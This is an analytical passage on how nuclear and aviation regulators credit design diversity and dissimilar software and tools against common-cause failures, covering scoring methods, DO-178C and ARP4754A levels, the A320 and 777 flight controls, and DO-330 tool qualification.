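The attribute weights rest on the assumption that engineers use the most effective kinds of diversity most often. Wood and colleagues argue that designers choose defences based on past failures and failures they expect, and that poor combinations drop out over time. This is plausible, since an industry that kept suffering a certain kind of failure would probably try to prevent it. But engineers also choose a kind of diversity because it is cheap, because the equipment is available or because a regulator requires it. Wood and colleagues acknowledge this about the many plants that run analog and digital systems side by side. They do not count those plants as examples of strategy A, because cost and schedule seem to have produced the mixture.

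The 15 cases also reflect less experience than the word "designs" suggests. Four are recommendations or worked examples from researchers and regulators, and may not have been built. Two of the eight nuclear plants, Lungmen in Taiwan and Olkiluoto 3, were still putting their systems in place when the study was written. Olkiluoto 3 is the main example of strategy B, and its design could not yet draw on any experience of operating that combination.

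The report left nine cases out of the weights. Six were NASA spacecraft and airliners, which it excluded because their developers relied on mature development processes instead of diversity and because limits on size and weight restricted their options. The other three were an Austrian railway system, a position based on international standards, and the Dukovany plant in the Czech Republic, none of which relied on diversity against common-cause failure.

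Excluding the nine cases makes sense if the only aim is to rank kinds of diversity, because a system without diversity can't show which kind its designers would have preferred. But it means the survey can't show whether diversity works better than careful development, because it leaves out the systems that depended on careful development. The exclusions are also slightly inconsistent, because airliner flight controls are the main non-nuclear examples of strategy C. Including the nine cases would presumably have lowered the average, and therefore the passing score.

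The weights also depend on the counting method. The design and equipment-manufacturer attributes each have 15 recorded uses, but their weights are 1 and 0.25, because the calculation assumes that a system can use only one design criterion but all four manufacturer criteria. Two channels can't come from different manufacturers and also from the same one, although a large system might use each arrangement in different parts. Treating the manufacturer criteria as alternatives would have made that attribute's weight four times as large.

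The scoring also assumes that designers choose the attributes more or less independently. But the strategies are grouped by technology because that choice strongly affects most of the other attributes, so one decision can earn points under several headings, as the choice of the analog backup does.

### How firm the threshold is

An average is a strange pass mark for the designs that produced it, because some must fail unless they all score the same. The average here is 271, with a spread of 64 points either way, and a design 64 points below it would score 0.76. Several of the 15 designs probably score below 1, perhaps including some from plants that regulators had already accepted. Wood and colleagues say that the engineers behind the consensus would accept a design that scores above 1. That may be true, but some of those engineers had evidently accepted designs that score lower.

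With the published weights, one of the method's own baseline strategies fails. Strategy A scores about 1.4 and strategy B about 1.3, but strategy C scores 266 points, or 0.98, and narrowly misses the threshold. An applicant who adopts strategy C doesn't need the score, because matching a baseline is enough, so the two routes give different results for the same design.

Strategy C scores so close to the average that its result also depends on which figure for the average is right. The calculations use 271, but other passages in the appendix give 259 and 286. Strategy C would pass with 259 and fail by more with 286. The formula printed for one cell of the spreadsheet also gives "different designers" the weight that belongs to different companies, which is twice as large. That mistake would add 14 points to most designs, enough to let strategy C pass. The weights may also contain a counting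 error, because three criteria each have 16 recorded uses among only 15 designs.

As a check, two backup systems for American plants were scored. A Westinghouse system for transients without scram got 291 points, or 1.07. A diverse actuation system that an applicant had proposed for a pressurised water reactor got 336, or 1.24, which agreed with the NRC's own view that it was diverse enough. The score matched regulators' judgement in both cases, but both judgements were favourable. Scoring designs that reviewers had rejected, or designs whose channels had failed together, would have been more informative.

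The Westinghouse system does less than strategy C to separate its sources. Its two channels use different versions of one manufacturer's equipment and of one processor architecture, and separate management teams within one company develop them. It still scores higher than strategy C, mainly because it has more functional diversity. A certifier would want to know whether such a pair is less likely to fail together than two channels from different companies on unrelated processors, but can't tell from the score.

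Neither set of weights is based on failure data. The criterion weights come from Preckshot's judgement and the attribute weights from counting designs, so nothing in the method relates a score to a rate of joint failure. A backup that scores 1.3 might fail together with the main system half as often as one that scores 1.0, or just as often. An engineer therefore can't get a value for the dependency factor D from the spreadsheet.

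### The authors' defence

Wood and colleagues acknowledge most of this. They state that nobody can yet measure the effect of diversity, whether of one kind or of several combined. They cite British research on diverse software, which found no rigorous way to show that deliberately different systems will fail independently. But they think the qualitative evidence clearly shows that diversity makes systems more dependable, and that this justifies a qualitative method as long as the effect can't be measured.

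This is a reasonable defence of the three strategies. A regulator has to decide now whether to accept a design, and the practice of plants with similar equipment is a better guide than one reviewer's intuition. Publishing the combinations also lets applicants know in advance what the NRC is likely to accept, which previously depended largely on the experience and judgement of its staff.

The defence is weaker for the score. If nobody can quantify the effect of diversity, a score such as 1.28 can't measure how much protection a design has. Reviewers can still use it to compare a new design consistently with older ones, and two reviewers who agree on the criteria will get the same score. That would reduce the uncertainty that applicants complained about. But consistent scores can still be inaccurate, and a pass mark of 1 makes it easy to mistake the score for a measurement of protection.

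### What came afterwards

Like other reports in its series, NUREG/CR-7007 is not legally binding, and according to its introduction, publication does not mean the NRC endorses the designs and methods in it. Its scoring method has not been benchmarked, and NRC staff warn about it in their 2024 guidance. Benchmarking it would require comparing scores with how often real pairs of channels fail together. In their 2015 taxonomy, Wood and Korsah returned to the question of how much diversity is enough but did not settle it.

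A group in Kharkiv, Ukraine, with a co-author in the United States, has proposed a different kind of score. Kharchenko, Nikitina and Vilkomir (2014), in *Optimal Selection of Diversity Types for Safety-Critical Computer Systems*, wanted to find the cheapest pair of channels that reaches a required level of diversity, or the most diverse pair for a given budget. Their example uses seven types of diversity. An expert gives each type a weight, and the weights add up to 1:

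- chip technology, 0.30
- programming language, 0.20
- chip manufacturer, 0.15
- chip family, 0.13
- circuit-board production technology, 0.10
- circuit-board manufacturer, 0.07
- development and verification tools, 0.05

For each type, the expert also rates how different the two channels' options are, from 0 to 1. The pair's diversity is the weighted sum of these ratings. Its cost is the total price of its parts, adjusted to avoid counting anything twice when one part already includes it.

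This scheme improves on the Oak Ridge spreadsheet in how it handles choices that depend on each other. For example, choosing a chip manufacturer restricts the available chip technologies, languages and tools. The spreadsheet awards extra credit for such links, whereas Kharchenko and colleagues represent the restrictions as a graph and remove the combinations that nobody could build. In their example, this leaves 374 possible designs for a single channel, from which a program picks the best pair.

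Otherwise the Kharkiv scheme has the same weakness, since its weights also come from experts and not from failure data. The seven types in the example leave out functional and signal diversity, so two channels could score well even if they used the same sensors for the same function. Kharchenko and colleagues cite estimates that a system with two versions has anywhere from 5 to 90 per cent as many faults as a system with one. With a range that wide, a user can't tell what a diversity value of 0.5 should mean for safety.

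The paper's worked comparison also shows how easily such scores can mislead. It pairs one channel design with each of two possible partners, at a cost of 620 units for the first pair and 650 for the second. The printed diversity values of 0.49 and 0.73 make the second pair look much more diverse, but the terms printed beside them add up to only 0.42 and 0.38, which makes the cheaper pair more diverse.

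Even with the sums corrected, the ranking depends on the experts' weights. If they had swapped the weights for programming language (0.20) and circuit-board manufacturer (0.07), the values would be 0.33 and 0.40, and the more expensive pair would rank higher again.

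## What credit does aviation certification give for dissimilar software?

When an applicant shows that two channels are independent, aviation certifiers accept a lower development assurance level for one or both, but they do not score diversity. If an error in a single flight-control program could destroy an airliner, the applicant normally has to develop that program at level A. If two independent programs would both have to go wrong to destroy it, the applicant may develop both at level B, or one at level A and the other no lower than level C.

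This credit comes from ARP4754A, an industry guideline for developing aircraft and their systems, and its successor ARP4754B. DO-178C, the standard for the software itself, gives a much smaller credit by changing some of the verification work. None of these documents assigns a probability to a shared error.

### What DO-178C allows

RTCA, a US standards organisation, published DO-178C in 2011. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) accepts it as a way of showing that airborne software meets its regulations, and the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) accepts the equivalent European text, ED-12C. EASA's *AMC 20-115D Airborne Software Development Assurance Using EUROCAE ED-12 and RTCA DO-178* also covers using processes from the 1992 edition, DO-178B, for new software and moving to DO-178C when modifying older software.

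In DO-178C, dissimilar software is one of several ways for a system's architecture to limit the effects of an error. The others are partitioning, which stops programs from interfering with each other, and safety monitoring. Ashmore, Hadley and Sharp (2023), in *Reducing the Risk of a Software Common Mode Failure*, note two reservations in the standard. An error made before the versions diverge can appear in all of them, as when several teams write code from the same flawed requirements. The degree of dissimilarity, and therefore the protection it gives, also usually can't be measured. For these reasons, developers usually use dissimilarity in addition to the standard's other activities.

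The FAA's *DO-178B/C Differences Tool* (2014), a guide for the agency's certification engineers, lists no change to this passage since the 1992 edition, so the standard's position on measurement is more than 30 years old.

DO-178C describes dissimilar versions by how developers produce them. Developers may write the source code in different languages, use different compilers, run the versions on different processors, or give the requirements, design and code to separate teams whose contact they control. They usually combine several of these methods, all of which are forms of development independence.

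If an applicant uses dissimilar versions, some verification activities may change:

- Verification at the higher levels needs people who did not do the original work. When separate teams with limited contact develop the versions, the applicant can count the teams' separate work towards this independence.
- When the versions run on different types of processor, tests that compare their outputs can replace some of the checks that each program is compatible with its own processor.
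- When the versions use different languages and compilers from different suppliers, the applicant can measure test coverage on the source code alone. A level A program would otherwise need extra checks on any machine code that the compiler added.
- The applicant can also adjust the qualification of dissimilar development tools and test simulators.

In each case, the applicant has to show that the modified work would detect errors as well as the normal activities would. This limits the saving, because the applicant needs that evidence before it can drop any normal activity.

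The FAA's tool lists a note, new in DO-178C (2011), explaining that the text on independence does not discuss reducing software levels and is not intended to reduce them. DO-178C also dropped four paragraphs from DO-178B on software levels and on programs working in parallel or in series. These matters are now decided in the safety assessment of the whole system, under ARP4754A.

### Lower levels for independent channels

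A failure condition is catastrophic if it would prevent the aircraft from continuing to fly and land safely. Under ARP4754A, engineers identify each such condition and then each combination of errors that would be enough to cause it. The guideline calls such a combination a functional failure set, and its members are the functions and items (programs or pieces of hardware) involved. If one error is enough to cause the condition, the set has a single member.

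Pothon (2015), in *Dissimilar tools*, gives a simplified version of the guideline's table of levels, on which this one is based:

| Failure condition | Single member | Option 1 | Option 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophic | A | One member at A, the others no lower than C | Two members at B |
| Hazardous | B | One member at B, the others no lower than D | Two members at C |
| Major | C | One member at C, the others according to their own effects | Two members at D |

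The options apply only if the members are independent. Each member must also have at least the level that its own errors would require. For example, if an error in a backup program could by itself cause a hazardous condition, the backup needs at least level B, even where option 1 would otherwise allow C.

For software, a lower level mostly means less verification. A level A program must meet 71 DO-178C objectives, a level B program 69 and a level C program 62. One of the two objectives that level B omits is a demanding requirement for tests to show that each condition in a decision can change the outcome by itself. The other concerns machine code that does not trace back to the source code. Level B also requires independent checks on less of the work.

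The credit rarely saves enough work to offset building a second program, judging by the number of objectives, which is a crude measure of effort. Two level B programs have 138 objectives between them, while one level A program has 71. A manufacturer would therefore need another reason to build two programs, such as wanting a backup that can keep working despite an error in the main one.

The combinations are not calculated from failure rates. The table gives the same credit however often the two programs would fail together, so the judgement that they are independent matters a great deal.

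### What counts as independent

The four authorities that certify most large airliners have recently tried to agree on this judgement. The Certification Management Team's *Interpretation harmonization addressing Common Modes Errors in Critical Systems in Large Aircraft* reports on talks between the FAA, EASA and their Brazilian and Canadian counterparts, which ran from February 2022 to April 2025. The report separates two kinds of independence that can protect an aircraft from a development error:

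- Functional independence means that the channels perform different functions, with different sets of requirements. It protects against a mistake in the requirements.
- Item development independence means that developers produce the programs or hardware items differently enough that the same mistake is unlikely to appear in both. It protects against mistakes in design and implementation.

Functional independence is the harder of the two to fake. Writing the same requirement once as text and once as a diagram does not count, because both versions specify the same intended behaviour. There is no clear threshold for how different the behaviour must be. The Certification Management Team suggests looking for a simpler function, fewer sensors and a different way of handling signals. It considers a simple backup an effective way to avoid repeating the main channel's errors.

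Item independence has to match the kind of error it is meant to protect against. If two channels run the same source code built with different compilers, a compiler error may affect only one of them, but an error in the source code will affect both. Writing separate source code for each channel would address that error but leave both exposed to a mistake in their shared requirements.

ARP4754A assigns levels to functions and items separately. If two teams write programs from one set of requirements, those requirements are a single point of failure and stay at level A for a catastrophic condition. The two programs can still qualify for reduced levels if the teams developed them independently.

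### Assigning levels to a flight-control function

Suppose an airliner's computers control its pitch, the up-and-down movement of its nose, and the pilots have no mechanical link to the elevators. A main program calculates the elevator commands from the pilot's stick and many sensors. A monitor program checks these commands and disconnects the main program if they look wrong. A simple backup program then takes over and moves the elevators in proportion to the stick's movement.

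Two conditions would be catastrophic: losing pitch control altogether, and a large elevator movement that the pilot did not command. Three pairs of errors could cause them:

- The main program stops working, and so does the backup.
- The monitor disconnects a healthy main program, and the backup does not work.
- The main program sends a dangerous command, and the monitor misses it.

If the three programs are independent and an error in any one of them alone would have no more than a major effect, each pair needs either one program at level A and the other at level C or above, or both at level B.

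| Arrangement | Main program | Monitor | Backup |
|---|---|---|---|
| No independence | A | A | A |
| Option 1 | A | A | C |
| Option 2 | B | B | B |

Under option 1, the applicant has to develop at least two of the three programs at level A. If only the main program were at level A and the monitor and backup were both at level C, the monitor and backup would form a pair that breaks the rule. By the table alone, the level C program could be any of the three, even the main one, although a certifier might well object to that choice.

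The required levels depend on these assumptions as well as on the table. If the backup could move the elevators while the main program was still in control, an error in the backup alone could be catastrophic, so the backup would need level A. If one team wrote both the main program and the monitor, a single misunderstanding could produce a dangerous command and also stop the monitor from detecting it. The pair would then count as a single member, and both programs would need level A.

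### How the applicant shows independence

The applicant has to demonstrate independence, and the certifying authority decides whether to accept the argument. The usual method is common-mode analysis, described in an appendix to ARP4761A, the companion guideline on safety assessment. The analysis starts from the safety assessment's claims of independence, for example that the path commanding the flaps is independent of the path monitoring them. The analysts write a project-specific questionnaire of possible shared causes, go through it for each claim, and record the possible effects and anything that would limit them.

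The Certification Management Team found that this method gave limited guidance on development errors and recommended a separate, more detailed assessment of them. In that assessment, the applicant first looks for every place where one error could defeat an assumed independence. One way is to build fault trees that contain development errors instead of component failures. These trees must not include probabilities. The applicant then examines each combination of errors that could lead to a catastrophe, decides whether the design would tolerate a shared error there, and adds protection where feasible and useful.

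The report illustrates this with a hypothetical flap system. One computer has a command lane and a monitor lane, and both are needed to release the flap brakes and run the motor. The catastrophic conditions include sending the wrong flap position to the flight controls and losing the flaps without the crew knowing.

| What would have to go wrong | Outcome | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| The command program does not release the brakes, and the monitor program does not report the fault | Accepted | The programs have different functions and separate development records, and run on separate processors |
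| A requirements error stops the motor, and another stops the cockpit alert | Accepted | Different suppliers developed the two systems, which perform different functions |
| The monitor lane's processor does not let the brakes release and does not notice that the flaps are not moving | Rejected | One error in the processor could cause both |
| The same type of chip in both lanes sends out the wrong flap position | Accepted | A check code lets the flight controls detect the bad data and use a safe default |

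The third case looks like two errors on the fault tree, but both are in one processor. The fourth has no independence between the lanes, and the design is acceptable because another system catches the error. An applicant can therefore sometimes meet the aim without diversity where the shared error occurs.

The result also depends on how finely the analysts divide the system. If they treat "flight-control computing" as one block, they may miss an error shared by the normal control mode and the function that switches to a backup mode. If they divide it into individual filters and limiters, each piece may look simple enough to be free of errors, and they may miss errors in how the pieces work together.

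An applicant that relies on diversity has to describe what differs, what stays the same and which errors the difference would catch. The Certification Management Team warns against diversity for its own sake. It also recommends putting protection at a high level in the design, such as a broad monitor of the aircraft's behaviour, because this usually covers more kinds of error than a difference in source code or compilers. But a monitor adds complexity, which can introduce new errors.

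The team calls the whole assessment "inherently subjective" and advises applicants to involve the authority early, before changes become expensive. Certifiers therefore have a common set of questions to ask but may weigh the answers differently.

### The Airbus A320 and the Boeing 777

The manufacturers of two well-known aircraft used dissimilarity in different ways. Both aircraft entered service before ARP4754A appeared in 2010, so their designers did not use its table.

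The A320, which entered service in 1988, was the first civil aircraft with a digital electrical flight-control system. Ashmore and colleagues, drawing on a 1993 paper by Brière and Traverse, describe its two types of flight-control computer. One, made by Thomson-CSF with a Motorola 68010 processor, controls the elevators and ailerons. The other, made by SFENA and Aérospatiale with an Intel 80186, controls the spoilers and elevators. Each computer has a control channel and a monitoring channel, so the system has four different programs. Airbus also used separate teams and different programming languages.

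As in the Airbus pairs that Bishop describes, a computer disconnects itself if its two channels disagree for long enough, and another takes over. One working computer is enough to control the aircraft. The two types of computer can also control roll with different surfaces, ailerons or spoilers, so the pair has some functional diversity as well as different software.

The pilots also have a limited mechanical backup, which lets them use the tailplane to control pitch and the rudder to control yaw, the side-to-side movement of the nose. Airbus did not count this backup towards the safety objectives of the electrical system.

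Airbus developed the software to the most stringent level of DO-178A, the standard then in force. It treated the differences between the programs as an additional precaution, not as a reason to do less work on any of them. This matches the position in DO-178C.

By December 1992, the fleet had flown 1.5 million hours, and one aircraft had lost both of its elevator and aileron computers. The air conditioning had failed, and the computers came from a batch with a component that could not tolerate the full temperature range. The spoiler and elevator computers took over successfully. This is good evidence for using different equipment, because identical computers from the same batch might all have failed. But the cause was a hardware defect, so the case does not show whether separately written programs would avoid the same software error.

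Boeing's 777 has three identical primary flight computers. Each contains three computing lanes with different processors: an Intel 80486, a Motorola 68040 and an AMD 29050. All the software is in Ada, but the processors need different compilers. If a processor or compiler contains an error, the other two lanes in each computer can reveal it. The system takes the middle value of the three computers' outputs, so one computer's wrong output cannot control the aircraft.

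Accounts of the 777's software differ. Ashmore and colleagues, relying on a 2001 paper by the Boeing engineer Yeh, write that different teams developed the software for each type of lane. The more common account is that Boeing used the same application software in every lane and compiled it separately for each processor. Although they describe separate teams, Ashmore and colleagues conclude that most of the dissimilarity came from the hardware and compilers.

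Boeing's experience on the 7J7, an earlier project that led to the 777's flight controls, gave it a reason to doubt the value of separate programming teams. The teams had to ask so many questions about the requirements that, in Yeh's view, they irreparably lost their independence. The questions were presumably necessary, since a team that guesses at an unclear requirement may build the wrong thing. But when the same people answer every team's questions, they can pass on the same misunderstanding to all of them. If specification errors are the main danger, effort may be better spent on careful work on one specification than on writing three programs from it.

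| | Airbus A320 | Boeing 777 |
|---|---|---|
| Computers | Two dissimilar types | Three identical computers |
| Dissimilar processors | Between the two types of computer | Between the three lanes in each computer |
| Application software | Four different programs | Common software, or separately developed versions from the same requirements |
| An error in one compiler | Affects the programs that use it | Affects one of the three lanes in each computer |
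| An error in a shared requirement | Can affect every program that implements it | Can affect all nine lanes |

The Airbus approach offers more protection against coding errors, and the Boeing approach relies more on getting the common software right. Neither manufacturer claimed a specific amount of protection from its dissimilarity, and operating experience could not easily have supported such a claim. The 777 requirement allows the primary flight computers to fail in a way that prevents safe flight and landing at most once in ten billion flight hours. By the end of 1992, the A320 had flown about 1/6,700 of that number of hours.

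### Is careful development enough?

The level table appears to allow an applicant to develop one program at level A and run it in every computer. Redundant hardware would handle random faults, and careful development would make program errors unlikely. Regulators and manufacturers have long disagreed about whether this is enough. Before the talks, each of the four authorities had its own document on shared errors in critical systems, and manufacturers complained that the differences made approvals slow and inefficient.

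The authorities agreed that careful development is necessary but does not replace a design that can tolerate errors. They reason from the rule that no single failure may cause a catastrophe. A development error can cause the same failure in several channels, so an applicant has to consider such errors too. A level A program that runs in every computer is therefore a weakness that the applicant must address, even though it satisfies the level table.

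They did not require every system to tolerate every error. The Certification Management Team compares the problem to protecting an aircraft from a burst tyre or a fragment of a broken engine. Designers separate the systems that such an event could damage, but if the airframe doesn't have enough room to separate all of them, they have to show that they have taken all practical precautions. The applicant similarly has to reduce the remaining exposure to development errors as far as the state of the art allows, and justify what is left. This is stricter than relying on level A, but people can disagree about what counts as "practical".

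The report accepts that designers may struggle to write diverse high-level specifications for flight control laws, the rules that turn the pilot's inputs into movements of the control surfaces. It suggests that a monitor at the system or aircraft level may protect against an error in the control laws instead.

Where protection is impractical, applicants can offer other evidence, but the authorities do not regard it as a substitute for tolerance:

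- Service history can help to justify a widely used component, but rarely a whole system.
- Simplicity counts only if tests and analysis can cover all the component's foreseeable behaviour.
- Extra testing can reduce the chance of an error, but cannot cover every state of a complex system.
- Pilots can help only if they notice the problem and have time to correct it, which is unlikely when a control surface moves suddenly near the ground.

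A long service history can show that a software error is rare, but it does not rule out redundant computers failing together when the error is triggered. In June 2020, all three primary flight-control computers of a China Airlines A330 failed almost simultaneously as it landed in Taipei. The crew lost the ground spoilers, thrust reversers and automatic brakes, and stopped the aircraft with manual braking about 30 feet before the end of the runway. According to Ashmore and colleagues, the software had supported more than 8.7 million flight cycles without another such event.

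Ashmore and colleagues are more sceptical of diversity than the authorities. They conclude from the A320 and 777 that design diversity "cannot be relied upon" to protect against common-cause software failures. Shared requirements and the experiments on separately written programs partly support this, but the two aircraft are weaker evidence. Airbus chose not to claim a reliability benefit from its different programs, though there may have been one, and the 777 had only limited software diversity.

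They recommend combining several protections, including careful development, partitioning, different inputs, diverse designs, failure detection and the ability to restart. To help engineers choose, they rate eight approaches against eleven criteria, most of them kinds of failure. Design diversity rates high for protecting against errors triggered by a particular sequence of events. It rates only moderate for unusual conditions that persist, such as an aircraft flying upside down, and extensive testing rates higher for those conditions. They acknowledge that the ratings are subjective, and they give no overall score.

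The authorities agreed on the method and the documents they expect, but concluded that they could not fully harmonise which results are acceptable without becoming too prescriptive. An applicant can now prepare one assessment for all four authorities, but each still decides for itself whether the remaining exposure is acceptable. The authorities did not evaluate the FAA's new system-safety rule, Amendment 25-152, which the agency completed as they were finishing their report, but they expect it to make little difference to their conclusions.

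## What credit does aviation give when one software tool checks another?

An aviation applicant does not have to show that a software tool is reliable if something else adequately checks the tool's output. Suppose a program writes the source code for an airliner's flight controls. Without a check on that code, the applicant would have to develop the program about as carefully as the flight controls. If a second, dissimilar program checks the code, the first needs no approval of its own, and the checking program needs far less evidence than the first would have needed. But the applicant then can't use the tools to reduce its testing.

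### When a tool needs approval

Tool qualification is how an applicant earns credit for using a software tool on a particular aircraft system. Under DO-178C, an applicant has to qualify a tool if it eliminates, reduces or automates one of the standard's processes and nobody verifies its output. The detailed requirements are in DO-330, a companion document from 2011 that EASA also recognises.

A compiler, which turns source code into machine code, could easily put an error into an aircraft. Applicants still don't usually qualify their compilers, because they test the compiled program, according to *FTP1055 Tool Qualification Impacts* (2020) from the Forum for Aeronautical Software, a user group for the standards. An autocode generator turns diagrams of the control logic into source code. But if engineers stop reviewing that code against the diagrams, qualifying the generator has to provide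 the confidence that the review used to provide.

DO-178C sorts tools by the harm they could do:

- Criterion 1 covers tools whose output becomes part of the airborne software, such as autocode generators. These can insert an error.
- Criterion 2 covers tools that can only miss an error, but whose results the applicant also uses to drop or reduce some other process. One example is a proof tool whose results justify skipping certain tests.
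- Criterion 3 covers tools that can only miss an error and replace nothing beyond their own task. One example is a program that checks whether code follows the project's coding standard.

The same tool can fall under criterion 2 or criterion 3, depending on what the applicant claims for it. *DO-330/ED-215 Benefits of the New Tool Qualification Document* (Pothon, 2013) explains that DO-178C relies on several successive checks to catch errors. A criterion 2 claim removes one of those checks, so the tool needs stronger evidence.

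The criterion and the software's own level together determine the tool qualification level (TQL), from TQL-1, the most demanding, to TQL-5:

| Software level | Criterion 1 | Criterion 2 | Criterion 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | TQL-1 | TQL-4 | TQL-5 |
| B | TQL-2 | TQL-4 | TQL-5 |
| C | TQL-3 | TQL-5 | TQL-5 |
| D | TQL-4 | TQL-5 | TQL-5 |

A TQL-1 tool must meet 76 objectives and a TQL-5 tool only 14. At TQL-5, the applicant writes down what it needs the tool to do and shows that the installed tool does it, without any evidence of how the developers built it. According to *The DO-178C/ED-12C Standards Suite* by AdaCore, which sells development tools, a tool is qualified only for one project and for specific credit, so vendors should describe their products as "qualifiable".

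### Conditions for the checking tool

An appendix to DO-330 answers common questions about tools, and question D.7 asks how an applicant might use a qualified tool to verify the output of an unqualified one. The answer is explanatory material and adds no requirements. It covers four matters:

- Coverage: DO-178C sets several verification objectives for the unqualified tool's output. The applicant has to work out which of them the checking tool can satisfy, and cover the others in some other way.
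- Operating conditions: The applicant has to consider how it configures and sets up the checking tool.
- Protection: The unqualified tool must not be able to interfere with the checking tool.
- Common-cause avoidance: A single error should not affect both tools.

Protection between the tools matters most when they run in parallel or on the same workstation. In his 2015 paper on dissimilar tools, Pothon says the applicant should show that neither tool can modify the other's output. Developers can separate the tools in memory and in time, or deactivate functions that might interfere. The tools need more protection if the objective itself requires independent verification.

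D.7 gives two examples of how to avoid common causes. In the first, separate people develop the checking tool in a separate life cycle, though they may work for the same organisation. In the second, the checking tool uses a different technical approach, much as a student might solve an equation and check the answer by substituting it back in.

Separate development can be hard to prove. According to D.7, the applicant may need more development records than qualification normally requires. At TQL-5, qualification requires none. An applicant may therefore be able to qualify a commercial checking tool without the vendor's help, but be unable to show that it is independent of the tool it checks.

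D.7 already raises the problem of common components, but Pothon is stricter and concludes that dissimilar tools cannot share any, including libraries. He doubts that two tools written in the same language would count as dissimilar, because they would depend on the same compiler or interpreter. Preckshot gave little weight to a difference in language, but Pothon is worried about a bug in that shared compiler or interpreter.

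The qualification rules might not reveal such a bug. Forum for Aeronautical Software's *FTP1009 Qualification of Tools Used to Develop or Verify a Software Tool* (2017) explains that an applicant may have to qualify the tools used to build a TQL-1 to TQL-4 tool, but not those used to build a TQL-5 tool. If one faulty compiler built both an unqualified generator and its TQL-5 checker, probably only the argument that the two tools are dissimilar would expose the shared compiler.

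### Two code generators and a comparator

Pothon's first use case starts with an applicant that wants to use an unqualified autocode generator for level A software. Qualifying the generator would mean TQL-1. Instead, the applicant obtains a second, dissimilar generator and a comparator, and uses them in three steps:

1. The production generator turns the design model into the source code that will fly.
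2. The checking generator turns the same model into a second version of the code, which never flies.
3. The comparator reports any differences between the two versions.

For example, the model might contain a block that keeps an elevator command between two limits. If the production generator leaves out the lower limit, the comparator will report a difference unless the checking generator leaves it out too.

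The production generator needs no qualification, because the other two tools verify its output. The checking generator and the comparator count as one tool. It can miss an error but can't insert one, so it falls under criterion 3 and needs only TQL-5. This holds for software at levels B, C and D, provided the applicant claims credit for only some of the source code verification objectives.

This approach involves 14 objectives instead of 76, but a comparison does not satisfy any verification objective by itself, because two matching versions of the code could both depart from the detailed requirements or the software's architecture. The applicant therefore has to specify which errors the combined tool will detect. A typical requirement would be that, for each element of the design model, the tool reports an error unless the source code exactly matches a given sequence.

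The applicant then has to show by testing that the tool detects errors in every element the model may contain, in any permitted combination. This may take a very large number of tests. The tool should also detect code that corresponds to nothing in the model, which is difficult to specify in advance. Pothon thinks the requirements for the combined tool may be harder to write than those for a code generator, so developing the checker still involves much of the work the applicant hoped to avoid.

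Even then, some objectives can't be met this way. The applicant usually can't determine the program's longest running time, or how much memory it will use for temporary data, by inspecting source code. The tool can check only the coding rules its developers built into it, and a person still has to review at least the production generator's log to confirm that the generator processed every requirement.

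The specification describes which errors the checker must find, not how it finds them, so it would be the same if the checker worked without a second generator. The credit therefore comes mainly from demonstrating that the checker finds those errors. Dissimilarity supports the credit by making it less likely that the two tools share an error the tests missed. An applicant does not have to measure how often the tools make the same error.

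Pothon considers three other arrangements, all of which need one TQL-5 tool at most:

| Arrangement | What needs TQL-5 | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Engineers compare the two versions of the code themselves | The checking generator | The engineers' work is not automated |
| Engineers review the second version, and a comparator shows that the production code is equivalent | The comparator | The versions must be so similar that reviewing the production code directly would take about as much work |
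| A reverse generator rebuilds the model from the production code, and a comparator checks it against the original | The reverse generator and comparator together | The same as for two generators and a comparator |

Applicants have successfully used tools to check generators that produce simple output, such as configuration files and databases, because they can define the correct content precisely, even for very large files. To check code generated from a functional design, they usually need several tools as well as manual reviews.

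### The testing credit that disappears

An applicant can earn credit with a qualified generator that it cannot earn with an unqualified one, however well it checks the output. DO-178C requires developers to test the compiled program against its detailed, or low-level, requirements. Another question in DO-330's appendix, D.8, describes three ways to meet these testing objectives with a qualified generator. In one, the applicant tests the generator on a representative set of input files as part of its qualification. Pothon explains that the applicant does this work once, and it can replace tests that the applicant would otherwise repeat for every new version of the airborne software.

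An applicant with an unqualified generator can't make that substitution. The comparator may show that the production code matches the expected code, but the developers still have to run the full set of tests. This arrangement avoids the one-time work of qualifying the generator but gives up a recurring saving in testing. It therefore makes most sense for a project that will rarely change its software, or one that can't get enough information from a vendor to qualify the generator.

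If the applicant also used the combined tool's results to justify dropping some other process, criterion 2 would apply, and the tool would need TQL-4 for software at levels A and B.

### Two tools that both look for errors

Some applicants might prefer to run two dissimilar checkers on the same material and qualify both to a lower level, much as ARP4754A allows for airborne software. Pothon argues that the rule doesn't carry over directly, because two dissimilar programs change the architecture of the aircraft's systems, while two dissimilar tools only change how developers produce a single program. Many tool errors are also harmless, because the tool crashes or writes code that won't compile. An error is dangerous when the tool writes incorrect code that no later step detects.

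Pothon does see room for a lower qualification level under criterion 2. For software at levels A and B, an applicant might qualify two dissimilar checkers at TQL-5 instead of one at TQL-4. TQL-4 requires a full description of the tool's functions, more detail about its architecture, and verification that the tool meets its requirements. Vendors of commercial tools may not provide this information, and a second checker can make up for its absence. Both checkers must do the same verification, since two tools that look for different errors don't back each other up. Pothon considers this the main benefit of dissimilar tools, though a small one, because few commercial tools are in this category.

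Pothon finds no reduction under criterion 3, or under criterion 2 for software at levels C and D, because a single tool already needs only the lowest qualification level in those cases. One unqualified tool earns no credit, so any number of unqualified tools earn none, which he expresses as "n x 0 = 0". This rule concerns evidence, not how well the tools work, and he agrees that several unqualified tools may help to find errors.

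Certifiers have sometimes been more lenient about simple tasks, accepting two unqualified tools for comparing files, such as new test results against old ones. Formally qualifying such widely used tools would probably not uncover any errors, so Pothon thinks using a second, dissimilar tool may be a reasonable alternative.

### An unsettled rule

DO-330 mentions dissimilar tools as an example of an "alternative method for tool qualification", but does not define what credit they earn. Pothon wrote his paper after the Forum for Aeronautical Software had discussed the question and struggled to reach a consensus. The forum decided that the topic was outside its scope, and the proposed paper was withdrawn. Pothon and several of his reviewers were in the group that wrote DO-178C, so his reading is well informed, but it is one expert's view. He concludes that the benefits of dissimilar tools are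 "generally very low", and recommends agreeing any reduction with the certification authority early and case by case.

The Forum for Aeronautical Software returned to the question two years later in *FTP1018 DO-330/ED-215 Section 11.5 Dissimilar Tools* (2017), which states that dissimilar tools are not an alternative method of qualification, despite the example in DO-330. An alternative method would keep the required qualification level and meet the objectives in a different way, whereas using dissimilar tools changes which tools need qualification and at what level. Pothon takes the same position.

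The forum published no table of levels or worked cases, and its papers are not official guidance. Its 2020 paper confirms that a generator needs no qualification if the applicant verifies its output independently, which supports part of Pothon's first use case. Neither paper endorses his idea to replace one TQL-4 checker with two at TQL-5.

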